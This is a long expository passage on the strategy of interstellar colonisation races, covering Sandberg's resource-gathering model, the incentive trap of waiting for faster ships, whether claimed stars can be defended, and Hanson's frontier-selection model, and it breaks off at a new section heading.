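The poorer group first sends probes to the stars around it. These spread at 0.55c and collect 0.004 solar systems' worth of mass per cubic light year, roughly the density of stars near the Sun. Then the group puts everything it has gathered into one dash for the destination. It arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of the richer group.

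Under Sandberg's formula, the best time to stop gathering is after about 12 years. By then the settlers have spread nearly 7 light years and hold around five solar systems' worth of mass, some 25 times what their group started with, and they can make the dash at about 0.985c. They cannot win if they gather for less than 7 years, which leaves them too little energy, or for more than 40, which leaves them too little time, since even light takes 200 years to cover the distance.

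The example still works with the uneven spacing of real stars, because Alpha Centauri alone has about two solar masses and is 8 years away at 0.55c, which would be enough for the poorer group to win. The time it takes to build industry there is a bigger problem. Sandberg and Armstrong earlier estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. Adding those 40 years delays the poorer group's arrival from 214 years to 254, so it loses.

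Forty years hardly matter over longer distances. If the destination were 2 million light years away, the richer group would need about 2.4 million years at 0.83c, and the poorer group could spend most of 400,000 years gathering resources and still get there first. Sandberg calls the richer group's plan a major strategic mistake, because the group could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and launched its long-range probes from there. If both groups see this, they compete for the nearest stars, and the richer one has the advantage again.

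### Whether to wait for a faster ship

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled it. A civilisation that always expects faster ships may keep putting off its departure to avoid being overtaken, a problem Kennedy (2006) calls an incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel*. He also found that the trap ends, because there is a best date to leave.

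Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculates when to leave for a star if travel speeds keep rising. If speed doubles every *h* years, a trip that takes τ₀ years today takes τ₀/2^(t/h) years after a wait of *t*. Each further year of waiting delays departure by one year and shortens the trip by a fraction ln 2/h, which is 4.6% when speed doubles every 15 years. At that rate, waiting a year shortens a 100-year trip by 4.6 years but a 22-year trip by only about one year. A ship therefore arrives earliest if it leaves when the trip has come down to h/ln 2, or about 22 years. A civilisation facing a 100-year trip should wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now.

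Heller derives the 15 years from historical speeds, starting with a steam locomotive that moved at about a metre per second in 1804 and ending with Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Kennedy assumed much slower progress. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for a trip of 6 light years, which a civilisation would best begin in about 635 years and which would then take 145 years. Heller attributes a different total to him, 712 years, and warns that small changes in the growth rate change the prediction dramatically.

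Growth in speed also has to slow down near *c*. Heller accounts for this by modeling growth in energy instead of speed. He finds that once probes can reach 19.6% of the speed of light, waiting for faster ones no longer means reaching Alpha Centauri sooner. For a star 16.6 light years away the threshold is 57%, and for very distant stars it approaches *c*. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy argues that voyagers should plan on the known growth rate rather than wait for a breakthrough.

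With a rival in the race, the question is who arrives first. A probe that leaves *d* years late at speed v₂ beats an earlier probe at speed v₁ over a distance *L* if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

Sandberg points out that for probes travelling a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. He infers that rational groups might all wait until their technology is mature. The richer group would have no reason to leave before then, unless it expected further progress to add less speed than its wealth already does. The poorer group would lose a race that began then, so it might try to leave early without being noticed.

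### What a one-year head start is worth

Crossing 100,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way, shows how quickly the benefit of more energy falls.

| Speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of rest energy | Years of travel | Years saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 200,000 | |
| 0.8c | 0.67 | 125,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 101,010 | 24,000 |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 100,100 | 910 |
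| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100,010 | 90 |

On a trip of 100,000 light-years, going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy and saves 910 years. A group that spent nine centuries improving its engines to reach 0.999c would still arrive before a rival that left at the start at 0.99c. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c takes another 3.3 times the energy and saves only 90 years. Further increases can save at most 10 years, since nothing can travel faster than light. At high speed a probe trails a light ray by about L/(2γ²) years, where L is the distance in light-years and γ is the Lorentz factor, so doubling γ cuts the delay to a quarter.

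A year's head start therefore matters only between rivals with nearly the same speed. At γ = 10, over this distance, a rival whose γ is 0.1% higher makes up the year. Since γ is proportional to the resources behind each probe, launching a year earlier gives a group about the same advantage as a 0.1% larger budget.

At short range the launch date matters much more. A one-year lead at 0.99c is safe from any pursuer for the first 99 light years, because even light sent a year later could not catch up sooner. At 0.999c it is safe for 999 light years. So the first fast probe wins within some region around the Sun, however rich its rival is, and that region grows as probes get faster. The region is only a tiny part of the galaxy, but it includes the stars that a group would want to collect fuel from.

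### Fleets that refuel on the way

Sandberg's probes mostly coast. In a rival scenario, fast fleets gather matter as they go, build more ships and settle a whole cone of space ahead of them. People or AI systems aboard could also do research on the way, so a fleet that left at 0.99c might arrive at 0.999c.

Suppose a single coasting probe reaches a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way, and its settlers start spreading from where it lands. A fleet that left 10,000 years later at the same speed arrives spread out across the entire galaxy. By then the settlers can have gone at most 10,000 light years, which covers about 4% of the disc, so the fleet takes the rest.

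Refuelling could also give the leading ships a growing advantage, because they would reach each star or gas cloud first, use it, and leave less for anyone who follows. Resources at home would then matter less, and a small lead at the front would be worth much more than in Sandberg's model.

Collecting matter between stars is difficult at high speed. The matter is almost at rest, so a fleet has to bring it up to its own speed before using it, and conservation of energy and momentum limits how much the fleet can keep. Even with a perfect engine that turns matter into a beam of light, a fleet could add 58% of the mass it scoops up to its own at 0.5c, 7% at 0.99c and about 2% at 0.999c. The rest would go out as exhaust. Detours also add travel time, and a route 1% longer than a straight line cancels the whole gain from travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c.

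Occasional stops make more sense, because space expands during a long trip and slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Stopping and relaunching at full speed extends the probe's range. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at 0.5c can reach about 1.2 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years), and that stopping every billion years takes it 86% farther. The gain is 60% at 0.8c and small for probes very close to the speed of light. So refuelling helps most at moderate speeds, where a fleet can also keep more of what it collects.

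A group usually reaches distant stars sooner if it builds more industry before launching. At the Mercury plan's pace, one more year of growth lets the group launch the same number of probes at a γ of 27 instead of 10. The probes then cross 100,000 light years in about 435 fewer years, in exchange for a one-year delay. Waiting doesn't help when the target stars are nearby, when probes are already as fast as dust and heat allow, or when the group has used up everything it can claim around the Sun.

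## Whether a claimed star can be held

A group with 51% of the resources reaches a star 1,000 light years away about 14 years before a group with 49%. The richer group gains from this only if it still owns the star when the other group's probes arrive. Sandberg assumes that it does. Very few people have examined this assumption, and most of what they have written is essays, forum posts and guesses.

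### Burning the prize

Sandberg defends the assumption with the threat of scorched earth. An owner facing defeat could turn everything it holds into energy and let it escape into space, leaving the invader with a net loss.

The fewer resources an invasion takes, the more of the star system the owner must destroy to make it unprofitable. If the system is worth *V*, the invasion uses resources worth *C*, and the owner destroys a fraction *s* of the system before losing control, the invader's profit is (1 − *s*)*V* − *C*. If *C* is a tenth of *V*, the invasion is profitable unless the owner destroys at least nine-tenths of the system.

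The Sun holds 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and blowing it apart would take roughly the energy from converting the Earth's entire mass. The Sun takes more than 40 million years to radiate that much. An owner with the technology Sandberg assumes might manage it, but one with only a Dyson swarm could not do it in time. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković relies on a milder version in which the defenders destroy everything except the star. The invader would then have plenty of light but no solid material for collectors, unless it could extract some from the star.

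The threat also has to be believable. An owner about to lose might prefer to surrender nine-tenths of the system and keep the rest, and an invader who expects this will invade anyway and offer terms. Scorched earth works best if the owner has arranged in advance for the destruction to be automatic. Sandberg calls the tactic credible but does not discuss this kind of bargain.

A threat to burn one's own star would not deter an attacker who simply wants the owner gone, since the owner would mostly destroy itself by carrying out the threat. Such an attacker might hate the owner's religion, or fear what the owner will do in a thousand years.

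An attacker that wants only resources could also aim to deprive a rival of a star, if the resources it wants are further away. Nearby stars serve as fuel depots for the race to distant ones, so destroying a rival's depot removes a competitor for everything beyond it. The attacker benefits even if it can't capture the depot. Scorched earth therefore protects a star less well while there are still unclaimed stars to race for.

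### What distance does for the defender

If the threat to burn everything doesn't work, the owner has to fight. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between neighbouring galaxies. The analysis concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, mainly because the attacker is so far away. Distances within a galaxy are much shorter, which changes the numbers considerably.

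| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when its laser beam lands | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c, if the defender sees the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 110 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack. Wiblin thinks a civilisation that owned a galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot the size of a planet. He says this would destroy Earth in microseconds, though his figures give about a millisecond. But a beam cannot change course, so the attacker has to predict where the target will be.

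Suppose a habitat 10 light years away makes a random change of 10 metres per second in its speed. Ignoring the pull of its star, 20 years later it could be anywhere within about 6 million kilometres of where the attacker expects it. A beam carrying the full output of a Sun-like star, spread over that whole circle, would still deliver about 3 million watts per square metre, enough to melt iron. At 1,000 light years, the circle has 10,000 times the area, and the same beam delivers about a quarter of the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Dodging is therefore an excellent defence against attackers across the galaxy, but it works poorly against one at a nearby star unless the habitat can change its speed by much more.

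A Dyson swarm has a worse problem, because it cannot leave its star. An attacker who spread the output of a second Sun-like star over a disc as wide as Mercury's orbit would deliver four times the light that collectors there already receive. The attacker could also melt the collectors patch by patch by concentrating the beam. The owner could turn thin collectors edge-on to the beam, but they would then produce less power. Wiblin advises against depending on stars at all. A cautious civilisation would pull the hydrogen out of them and burn it in billions of habitats on random orbits, though somewhat less efficiently.

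Physical projectiles can steer towards a moving target as they approach, but they give the defender time to react. The defender only has to push them off course. Making a projectile miss by 1,000 kilometres takes a sideways push of about 280 metres per second if it is an hour away, and less than half a metre per second if it is a month away. The attacker can correct for a push only while the projectile's sensors and fuel last. The attacker can also launch the projectile at a higher speed, which takes much more energy but shortens the warning. A projectile launched from 100 light years away at 0.9999c arrives less than four days after the light from its launch.

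### A guess of one to five

The forum post that named the contest for the stars as the last of three stages of competition includes a guess, not based on a model, that the defender needs a fifth as much energy as the attacker, and possibly only a twentieth. At the first ratio, if one owner used an entire Dyson swarm to attack a star of the same size, the defender could hold it off with 20% of its own swarm and use the other 80% for something else.

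The author's reasons are more useful than the numbers. A debris field around the system would absorb the front of an attack and alert the defenders, who could then move their collectors or throw dust in the way. They would have their industry close by and could see what was happening, whereas an attacker 100 light years away would not know what defences its weapons would meet. It would also have to wait a century after the strike to learn whether it had worked, and by then the owner might have rebuilt. To be safe, the attacker would have to send enough to destroy everything at once. Even that might fail, because the owner could keep spacecraft outside the system, ready to return and build a new swarm from the wreckage.

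Rebuilding seems to deserve the most weight of these, since it works even if the attack succeeds. A debris field is less reassuring because, although it would stop grains and small projectiles, a laser strong enough to melt collectors would probably clear a path through dust as well.

The ratio also compares a single attacking star with a single defending star. An owner of ten stars could aim all of them at one star belonging to a neighbour, and at one to five would have twice the energy needed to overwhelm it. The neighbour's other stars would be too far away to help in time, although they could strike back at the ten stars, which would have put everything into the attack. If the guessed ratio is right, it protects neighbours of similar size from each other but does little for a small owner beside a big one.

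Defence takes resources even in peacetime. Because a laser arrives without warning, each star would need its debris field and watchers permanently. The author calls this a standing army and accepts the burden.

### The first years after landing

None of these protections exists when a probe lands. The same author expects the first arrival to have only a few years' lead over the next, and thinks fights between spacecraft strongly favour the attacker. In his rough timetable, this early stage lasts about 20 years, until the newcomer has a primitive swarm. The newcomer then needs at least another century before it can remove large amounts of gas from the star and spread out. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 40 years to put a new system's resources to use would make the early stage longer.

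A newcomer is also easy to find, because it has to brake, and a braking rocket points its exhaust towards its destination. Then it settles on an asteroid or planet whose orbit anyone can calculate. A rival close behind could crash one of its probes into the newcomer at full speed. At 0.99c, a 30-gram probe carries as much energy as a four-megaton bomb. The rival's second probe could brake behind the first and take the site, which is one reason to send escorts.

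However, the newcomer's industry grows about 20-fold in three years of steady growth at the pace of the Mercury plan, so a rival has to arrive soon or bring a great deal with it.

One speculative calculation, posted online, estimates the difference in strength between the fleets of two rival AIs. It starts from Project Daedalus, a fusion-powered spaceship designed in the 1970s. Daedalus would have weighed 54,000 tons, carried a payload of 500 tons and reached 0.12c, or only 0.06c if it had to brake itself. A rocket's top speed rises with the logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its payload, so each extra ton of fuel saves less time than the one before. On these figures, a ship of 5 million tons would take about 36 years to carry the same payload to Alpha Centauri, and a rival with 2.7 times the mass would get there about three and a half years sooner.

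The first fleet's industry keeps doubling in the years before the second fleet lands. The calculation gives at least two doublings, which would make the first fleet at least four times as strong by then. If industry doubles several times a year, the gap is about fifteen doublings, or a factor of 33,000. The second fleet might recover some of this by finding ore faster, but that should save it at most 3,000 hours, or about four months, because the search should take no longer than that.

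Luck in finding ore could let the later arrival overtake the earlier one only at extreme masses, which the calculation puts at a fuel-to-payload ratio of around a trillion. At that ratio, an AI with 2.7 times its rival's mass would arrive only about five months sooner, and a slow search for ore could use up most of its lead. At lower ratios, a modest advantage in resources at launch becomes a large one at the destination. If a weaker AI reached the star Wolf 359 unnoticed while its rival took the other nearby stars, it would have the better base for whatever lies in that direction.

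The calculation also suggests that a developed system could protect itself from stray probes with a small share of its resources. The estimated requirement is about a hundred telescopes to watch the asteroid belt, one for each planet, and many more for the icy bodies further out, plus one nuclear explosion to destroy each intruder. This assumes intruders are about as visible as Daedalus, but a probe of a few grams would be far harder to spot.

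### Neighbours who fear each other

The arguments so far treat war as a question of the resources it would take. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, argued in Nautilus in 2018 that fear would start interstellar wars, even between neighbours with peaceful intentions.

Settlers on different worlds would drift apart through evolution, politics, and technology that altered their bodies and minds. Eventually they might not understand one another's languages or motives, and might not believe that the others were conscious. Each world would arm in case the others attacked, and would see the others' weapons as preparation for an attack. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

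On Earth, governments settle such problems among their citizens. Torres thinks no government could do this between stars, because it would hear of trouble too late. Gliese 581, a fairly near star, is about 20 light years away, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to reach it. Torres does not trust deterrence either. If there were a great many armed civilisations, a victim might not know which one to punish. Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and even a short gap could be fatal. A civilisation that cannot rely on its neighbour being deterred might therefore strike first.

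Whether this follows depends heavily on how often a first strike works. Suppose two neighbours each own a star worth 100. A strike costs 1 and destroys the other side with probability *q*, and if it fails, retaliation costs 50. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour would otherwise strike first, with the same odds of success. Striking pays when

100pq² > 1 + 50(1 − q).

If strikes succeed 99% of the time, it is worthwhile to attack a neighbour with a 1.5% chance of attacking. At 90% the threshold is about 7%, and at 70% it is about 33%. If strikes succeed only half the time, attacking is never worthwhile, however hostile the neighbour is. Torres's argument therefore requires weapons that nearly always work. If they do, each side has more reason to fear the other, because it knows the other is making the same calculation. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the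 Hobbesian Trap* (2024), Kuusela and Roy simulated civilisations that were unsure of each other's intentions and found that the temptation to strike first grows when civilisations reason about one another's reasoning.

In part of his reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that minds which no longer evolve that way would lose it. This doesn't really answer Torres, whose civilisations could attack out of caution even if they weren't aggressive.

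His points about logistics are better. He thinks defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces, unless one side had far better technology. Anyone seeking plunder could go to an undefended star instead. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way, billions of stars would be left. That is a good reason not to invade, but it weakens as the galaxy fills up, and self-replicating probes would soon claim the remaining stars.

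Ćirković also rejects Torres's suggestion that weapons might one day destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would last tens of millions of years. But a pre-emptive strike only has to destroy a neighbour's star system, and this calculation doesn't rule that out.

He is right that distance matters more than Torres allows. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the Solar System. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, which he compares to the delays ancient empires lived with. He expects the isolation Torres describes only at thousands of light years. But lasers can be aimed more accurately at nearby stars, so the neighbours that can communicate most easily can also do each other the most harm.

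### When it pays to hurry

If defence is strong, Wiblin expects each galaxy to belong to whoever settled it first, so a few million years of settlement would decide who owns what for the rest of time. There would be little war afterwards. A member of a settled order who slipped away and fortified a star would be beyond punishment. If one unit of defence could hold off five of attack, the remaining members would need more than five times the defector's output to remove it.

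If defence is weak, a member gains much less by leaving early. The members who stayed at home would have the Sun's output and could wreck or seize the defector's star. Knowing this might keep everyone at home. But the Sun is just as easy to target, so a defector who got established could threaten them too. Ownership would then depend on who was stronger at each moment, and no one could stop arming until one side had beaten the rest.

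The two estimates of timing suggest an intermediate case, in which a new settlement is open to attack for 20 to 40 years and hard to dislodge after that. Fast-growing industry could shorten the vulnerable period to a year or two. To hold the star, a defector would need to arrive ahead of its pursuers by more than this period. Suppose it leaves at 0.5c for a star 20 light years away, and the others can send pursuers at 0.99c. To have 20 years there before they arrive, it must leave about 40 years ahead of them.

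## Hanson's model of burning the cosmic commons

A defector that holds its first star can use it to launch more probes, and the settlements those probes establish can do the same. After enough rounds, the colonists at the front may want very different things from those who left the Solar System. In a 1998 paper, Hanson tries to work out what those at the front would be like.

Hanson, an economist, was interested in why we see no aliens. He thought astronomers were relying on intuitions about society, with some assuming that life fills every niche and others that advanced civilisations outgrow the urge to expand. A remark by Carl Feynman gave him another approach. The leading edge of settlement will eventually consist of whoever spreads fastest, because everyone else will have fallen behind. This frontier selection can operate even if most settlers would rather stop at the first pleasant star.

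### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is a desert dotted with oases such as stars. A self-replicating probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony then launches seeds towards oases farther out. Four assumptions do most of the work:

- Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases.
- The first seed to land at an oasis owns it.
- Settlers' values vary, or change over time, and each colony is free to act on its own.
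- Settlement has gone on for many generations.

Hanson also assumes that every oasis is alike, that the space between them is equally dangerous everywhere, and that technology has stopped improving. A seed gets one attempt at landing and fails if the oasis is already occupied. Each colony chooses how long to stay before launching, how fast and how sturdy to make its seeds, and how far to send them.

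Growth from one generation to the next is

G = R/(C·A).

*R* is the resources the colony has accumulated by the time it launches, minus those used for launch equipment. *C* is the resources needed for one seed, so the colony launches *R*/*C* seeds. *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight, and it rises with distance. If a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, *G* is 1,000.

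A generation lasts T = s + x/v, where *s* is the length of the colony's stay, *x* is the distance its seeds fly and *v* is their speed. The front advances by *x* in each generation, so its average speed is x/T. Under Hanson's frontier condition, x/T is as large as it can be while G is at least 1.

### Why only one seed survives

Suppose each colony at the front has 1,000 surviving daughters. Any colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or send its seeds a little farther and lose more of them. It would still have plenty of descendants, and they would reach the next stars first, leaving colonies that kept the old policy behind the front. Settlers can keep trading survivors for speed until each colony has only one surviving daughter (G = 1). Any further trade would make the lineage die out.

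At a stable front, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony. A colony may grow enormously, but losses in flight cancel that growth. The colony uses nearly everything it builds to launch seeds.

In an invented example, a colony starts with resources worth one seed and takes ten years to set up. Its resources then double every year for 30 years, until it has used up the best asteroids and growth slows to one doubling every five years. At year 40 it can launch 2^30 seeds, or about a billion. They fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every ten light years.

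| Distance each seed flies | Surviving daughters per colony | Years per generation | Years to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | about 1 million | 240 | 240,000 |
| 200 light years | about 1,000 | 440 | 220,000 |
| 300 light years | 1 | 640 | 213,333 |

A lineage in which each colony founds a million daughter colonies takes almost 27,000 years longer to cross the galaxy than one that barely replaces itself, so the stars would already be occupied when it arrived. Launching five years before or after year 40 also slows the colonization wave.

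The same example shows how strongly selection acts against colonies that spend their resources on themselves. If each colony in a lineage spends half its resources this way, it loses one doubling, which shortens each flight from 300 light years to 290. The lineage then reaches the far side of the galaxy 460 years late. That delay is less than a year and a half per generation, so ordinary differences in launch dates could hide it for a long time, but over hundreds of generations it puts the lineage well behind the front. Even a lineage that spent nine-tenths of its resources on itself would be only about 1,700 years late, because the distance seeds can fly depends on the logarithm of their number.

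The requirement of one survivor per colony applies to a flat front. Near the Sun, the front is a small sphere, and each colony needs more than one survivor on average to cover its growing surface. With flights of 300 light years, each colony needs about 1.7 survivors at 1,000 light years from the Sun, but only 1.06 at 10,000 light years.

### Paying a million times more for a sturdier seed

A colony could launch a vast number of seeds that each use few resources, or a few seeds that each use many. Hanson compares these options assuming a constant risk per light year, so that *A* grows exponentially with distance. Halving this risk then reduces *A* to its square root.

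If a colony needs a trillion plain seeds for one to survive, it needs only a million seeds that are twice as sturdy, and only a thousand if their sturdiness doubles again. The first improvement is therefore worthwhile even if each seed takes nearly a million times as many resources to make, and the second is worthwhile if it multiplies the resources per seed by less than a further thousand.

The comparison assumes a trip so dangerous that only one plain seed in a trillion survives. If one in a hundred survives, halving the risk justifies using only ten times the resources per seed. But frontier settlers choose long and dangerous flights, so by Hanson's reasoning they have a strong incentive to spend resources on armour and repair. Any other invention that halved the risk everywhere would be worth as much to them.

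### Staying until growth slows

One of the paper's less quoted results concerns when to leave. If the risk per light year is constant, the distance that seeds can fly while leaving one survivor is proportional to ln(R/C). The time spent in flight per light year is fixed by the seeds' speed, so a colony makes the wave as fast as possible by maximising

ln(R/C)/s,

which is its average growth rate over its stay, once it has paid for a seed. While the colony is growing faster than this average, staying raises the average. The colony should launch when its current growth rate falls to the average. In the invented example, the average at year 40 is one doubling every 16 months. Growth then drops to one doubling every five years, so it is time to go.

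Hanson concludes that settlers should not leave the Solar System in earnest until growth here begins to slow. So far, growth has sped up. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 essay about life a million years from now, he writes that our ancestors' numbers doubled every quarter of a million years, then every thousand years once they farmed, and that the economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks another jump could shorten the doubling time to two weeks.

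An actor that left for the stars in the middle of an industrial explosion would give up most of its potential fleet, and latecomers would overtake it on any long route. If industry doubles every month, a group that waits a year can launch about 4,000 times as many seeds. Given the losses in the example, those seeds could fly 120 light years farther with the same number surviving.

The same reasoning does not apply to the asteroids, because growth in the Solar System depends on material. A group that waits while rivals take the asteroids may lose the growth it was waiting for. An actor shut out by a rival, or confined to a small share by a treaty, would stop growing sooner and have less reason to stay. Hanson finds a similar pattern among neighbouring colonies, where at any given time those whose growth has fallen to a certain rate leave while faster-growing ones wait. So the first member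 of the order to leave for the stars might be one that did badly at home, rather than its leader.

The 2008 essay adds that as long as the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun anyone who had left without permission. Once growth slows, reprisals become harder the longer the settlers have been travelling. If this is right, leaving becomes more tempting at about the same time as it becomes harder to punish.

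Hanson notes that his result describes the first settlers only if they already have the values that the frontier will select for, or want their descendants to stay competitive there. He also leaves out improving technology and caution about risk, both of which probably matter most at the beginning. Constant risk is an idealisation. If it held exactly, a seed that wanted to avoid crowded stars would always prefer to fly on, so nobody would ever land. But Hanson gets the same advice for a wave that has settled into steady motion without assuming constant risk.

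### What the fire leaves

Hanson compares the colonization wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks almost untouched. Frontier settlers want resources that they can quickly turn into seeds, and they won't accept growth below some minimum rate. An asteroid rich in useful metals might support rapid growth, but gathering most of a star's light or lifting gas out of the star might take too long to be worthwhile.

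This makes the title somewhat misleading, because the slow resources may be by far the largest. Hanson needed to explain why so much is still there if settlers have already passed through. Astronomers had looked at 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found nothing intercepting as much as 1% of any star's light. A wave of settlers that used only the fast-growing resources would be consistent with that. Hanson did not claim to have shown that such a wave had passed, but he listed evidence astronomers could look for, such as a missing class of fast-growing resources and the wreckage of failed seeds.

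A few oases could remain unsettled. As stars fill up, a seed is less likely to find an empty one, and eventually the odds are too low to justify sending more. The share left empty could be minute, though, since a colony that can send a billion seeds might accept odds of one in a billion. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives another reason why worlds could stay unsettled. In its model, settlements have limited lifetimes, and some worlds stay empty after the front has crossed the galaxy because neighbouring settlements die out before they can settle them.

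A second, slower wave of settlers, content with slow-growing resources, might use what the first wave leaves behind. Hanson allows for this, and says that leaving such settlers out may be the paper's most serious omission. If both waves start at the Sun and the second travels at less than 79% of the speed of the first, then at any time it has covered less than half the volume that the first has. It would still reach most places eventually. The first wave could then do lasting damage only to the resources it had used up itself, and how large a share that would be is a separate dispute.

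### The hardscrapple frontier

In the 2008 essay, Hanson describes settlers whose lives are as hard as those of most wild animals today. They devote few resources to luxuries, because those resources could go into growth or speed, and they neglect what happens to a star system after their seeds have left. He thinks they could still find value and happiness, since a hard life would be all they had ever known.

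In Hanson's model, most settlers fall behind through bad luck or crowding, and he expects them to take risks to catch up. A seed travelling at an ordinary speed has no chance of regaining the front, so its makers would prefer a gamble between going much faster and going much slower. Hanson also imagines that some lineages might cooperate, forming "threads" of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. Threads that did this well would gradually take over more of the front, so competition there could select for cooperation within a group and against generosity towards outsiders.

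The essay differs most from the 1998 paper in what happens behind the front. In the 1998 paper, the few settlers left there hurry to catch up, and the region stays mostly empty. In the essay, a lineage can leave a tiny fraction of its resources with settlers who intend to stay, without losing much time. In the invented example, a lineage that left 1% at every stop would lose about six years crossing the whole galaxy. The people or machines that stayed could then fill the surrounding region.

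Hanson assumes the first settlers of a place could also keep it, because he expects even a moderately developed settlement to hold off invaders. Most of the settled galaxy would therefore belong to descendants of the first pioneers who stayed put. Selection in the race favors fast expansion, so it has little influence on what those descendants want, and Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary". A lineage that won the galaxy by expanding fast could therefore use it for something quite unlike racing.

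Hanson gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants. He says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it.

### Would landing first be enough?

The 1998 paper leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend a star. These differences matter because a new settlement that stays vulnerable for decades could lose its star to a rival that arrives soon after.

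If so, settlers at the front would have to use some of their resources for defence, and the fastest lineage might lose its stars to a slightly slower, better-armed one. But the front would move at nearly the same speed. If colonies spent half of their resources on defence, the wave would slow by about 0.2% in the example, the same as if they spent half on luxuries.

Long-range weapons could have a larger effect on the race. Hanson suggests that settlers who feared them would hide and choose unpredictable destinations. If older colonies could reliably destroy new ones, control of the front would depend on which settlers the older colonies tolerated as well as on speed.

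### Would settlers differ enough?

Hanson lists enough variation among settlers, enough stability across generations and enough generations as the key requirements for frontier selection. Settlers have to resemble their ancestors because, if a fast colony's descendants had completely unpredictable values, its speed would not indicate theirs, and selection could not accumulate over generations.

At the other extreme, settlers might all be alike. AI systems could perhaps copy their goals exactly, which biological parents cannot do. Hanson accepts that expansion would be slow if every settler wanted it to be and worked to prevent any neighbour or descendant from wanting anything else. But the uniformity would have to be almost perfect, because one or two lineages determined above all else to reach the front would be enough to end the slow expansion, given enough time. He also cites a 1984 simulation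 in which William Bainbridge found selection effects over fairly short interstellar distances.

*Against the Empire* (2008) is more hopeful. It argues that since we can already see where uncontrolled expansion leads, advanced civilisations are likely to see it too and commit early to a different path. Foreseeing the outcome gives a civilisation a good reason to want a different path, but gives us only a weak reason to expect that it will take one. Those who understand the problem and stay at home have no influence over the expansion front, and a minority that understands it equally well might still go.

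Selection also requires a conflict between spreading fast and looking after a place. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulated civilisations with different strategies, using a model adapted from the ecology of parasites and their hosts. In the simulations, more sustainable colonisers spread much more slowly, if at all. This fits Hanson's argument, but results from a simple ecological model are weak evidence of how actual settlers would behave.

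### How many hops does it take?

Armstrong and Sandberg reject Hanson's assumption of many generations. In their plan, a single solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy. The probes that arrive build a Dyson swarm and launch more probes to nearly every star in their new galaxy at once. Almost every star would be only two or three generations from the Sun. Values would have little time to drift towards those of the fastest spreaders, so Armstrong and Sandberg see no tendency to waste resources.

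Hanson's 1998 model lets settlers choose whatever hop length makes the wave fastest instead of assuming short hops, and how far they can go depends on how quickly seeds fail. His 2008 essay assumes that nobody can make a seed that reliably crosses a million light years in one voyage, so the fastest way to go very far is to stop often. The disagreement is therefore largely about dust and reliability.

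Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates suggest that probes can survive long flights between galaxies. They calculate that a sender needs to launch about 31 probes at 0.99c for one to reach the farthest galaxies within range. At that loss rate, half of the probes would survive a flight of about 2.7 billion light years. The estimate depends heavily on the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the sender would need about 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust as one of the two weakest parts of their plan.

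There is far more dust within galaxies than between them, and the danger comes from the larger grains. If a thousandth of the mass of the Milky Way's dust is in grains wider than a thousandth of a millimetre, with sizes distributed as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for intergalactic dust, then half the probes would survive about 4,400 light years, using Sandberg's figure for total dust density. In that case, 8 million probes would be enough for one to cross 100,000 light years. If the share were a hundredth, half would survive only about 440 light years, and crossing in one flight would take around 10^69 probes.

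Even in the second case, a colony with a billion seeds could send them 13,000 light years at a time and cross the galaxy in eight hops. For the crossing to take hundreds of hops, as in the invented example, seeds would have to fail more than 40 times as often as in the second case. They might, since these figures cover only dust, not faults that develop over thousands of years in flight. But if dust is the main danger, then under Hanson's own rule settlers would make a few very long hops, much as Armstrong and Sandberg propose.

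Stopping to gather resources near home would add only a few generations, because it no longer helps once probes reach their top speed. Sandberg points out that the 2013 plan was not designed for speed and that competition among the settlers might lead to different strategies.

With few generations, rivals could still race, but most of the selection would happen at the Sun. A lineage that spent half its resources on itself would be only about four years behind after three hops like those in the example, and a slightly earlier launch could make up the difference. The senders' intentions would also last much longer, because few later generations could change them. Whoever programmed the first probes might be choosing the values of settlers in every galaxy the probes reached.

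## How much a race would waste

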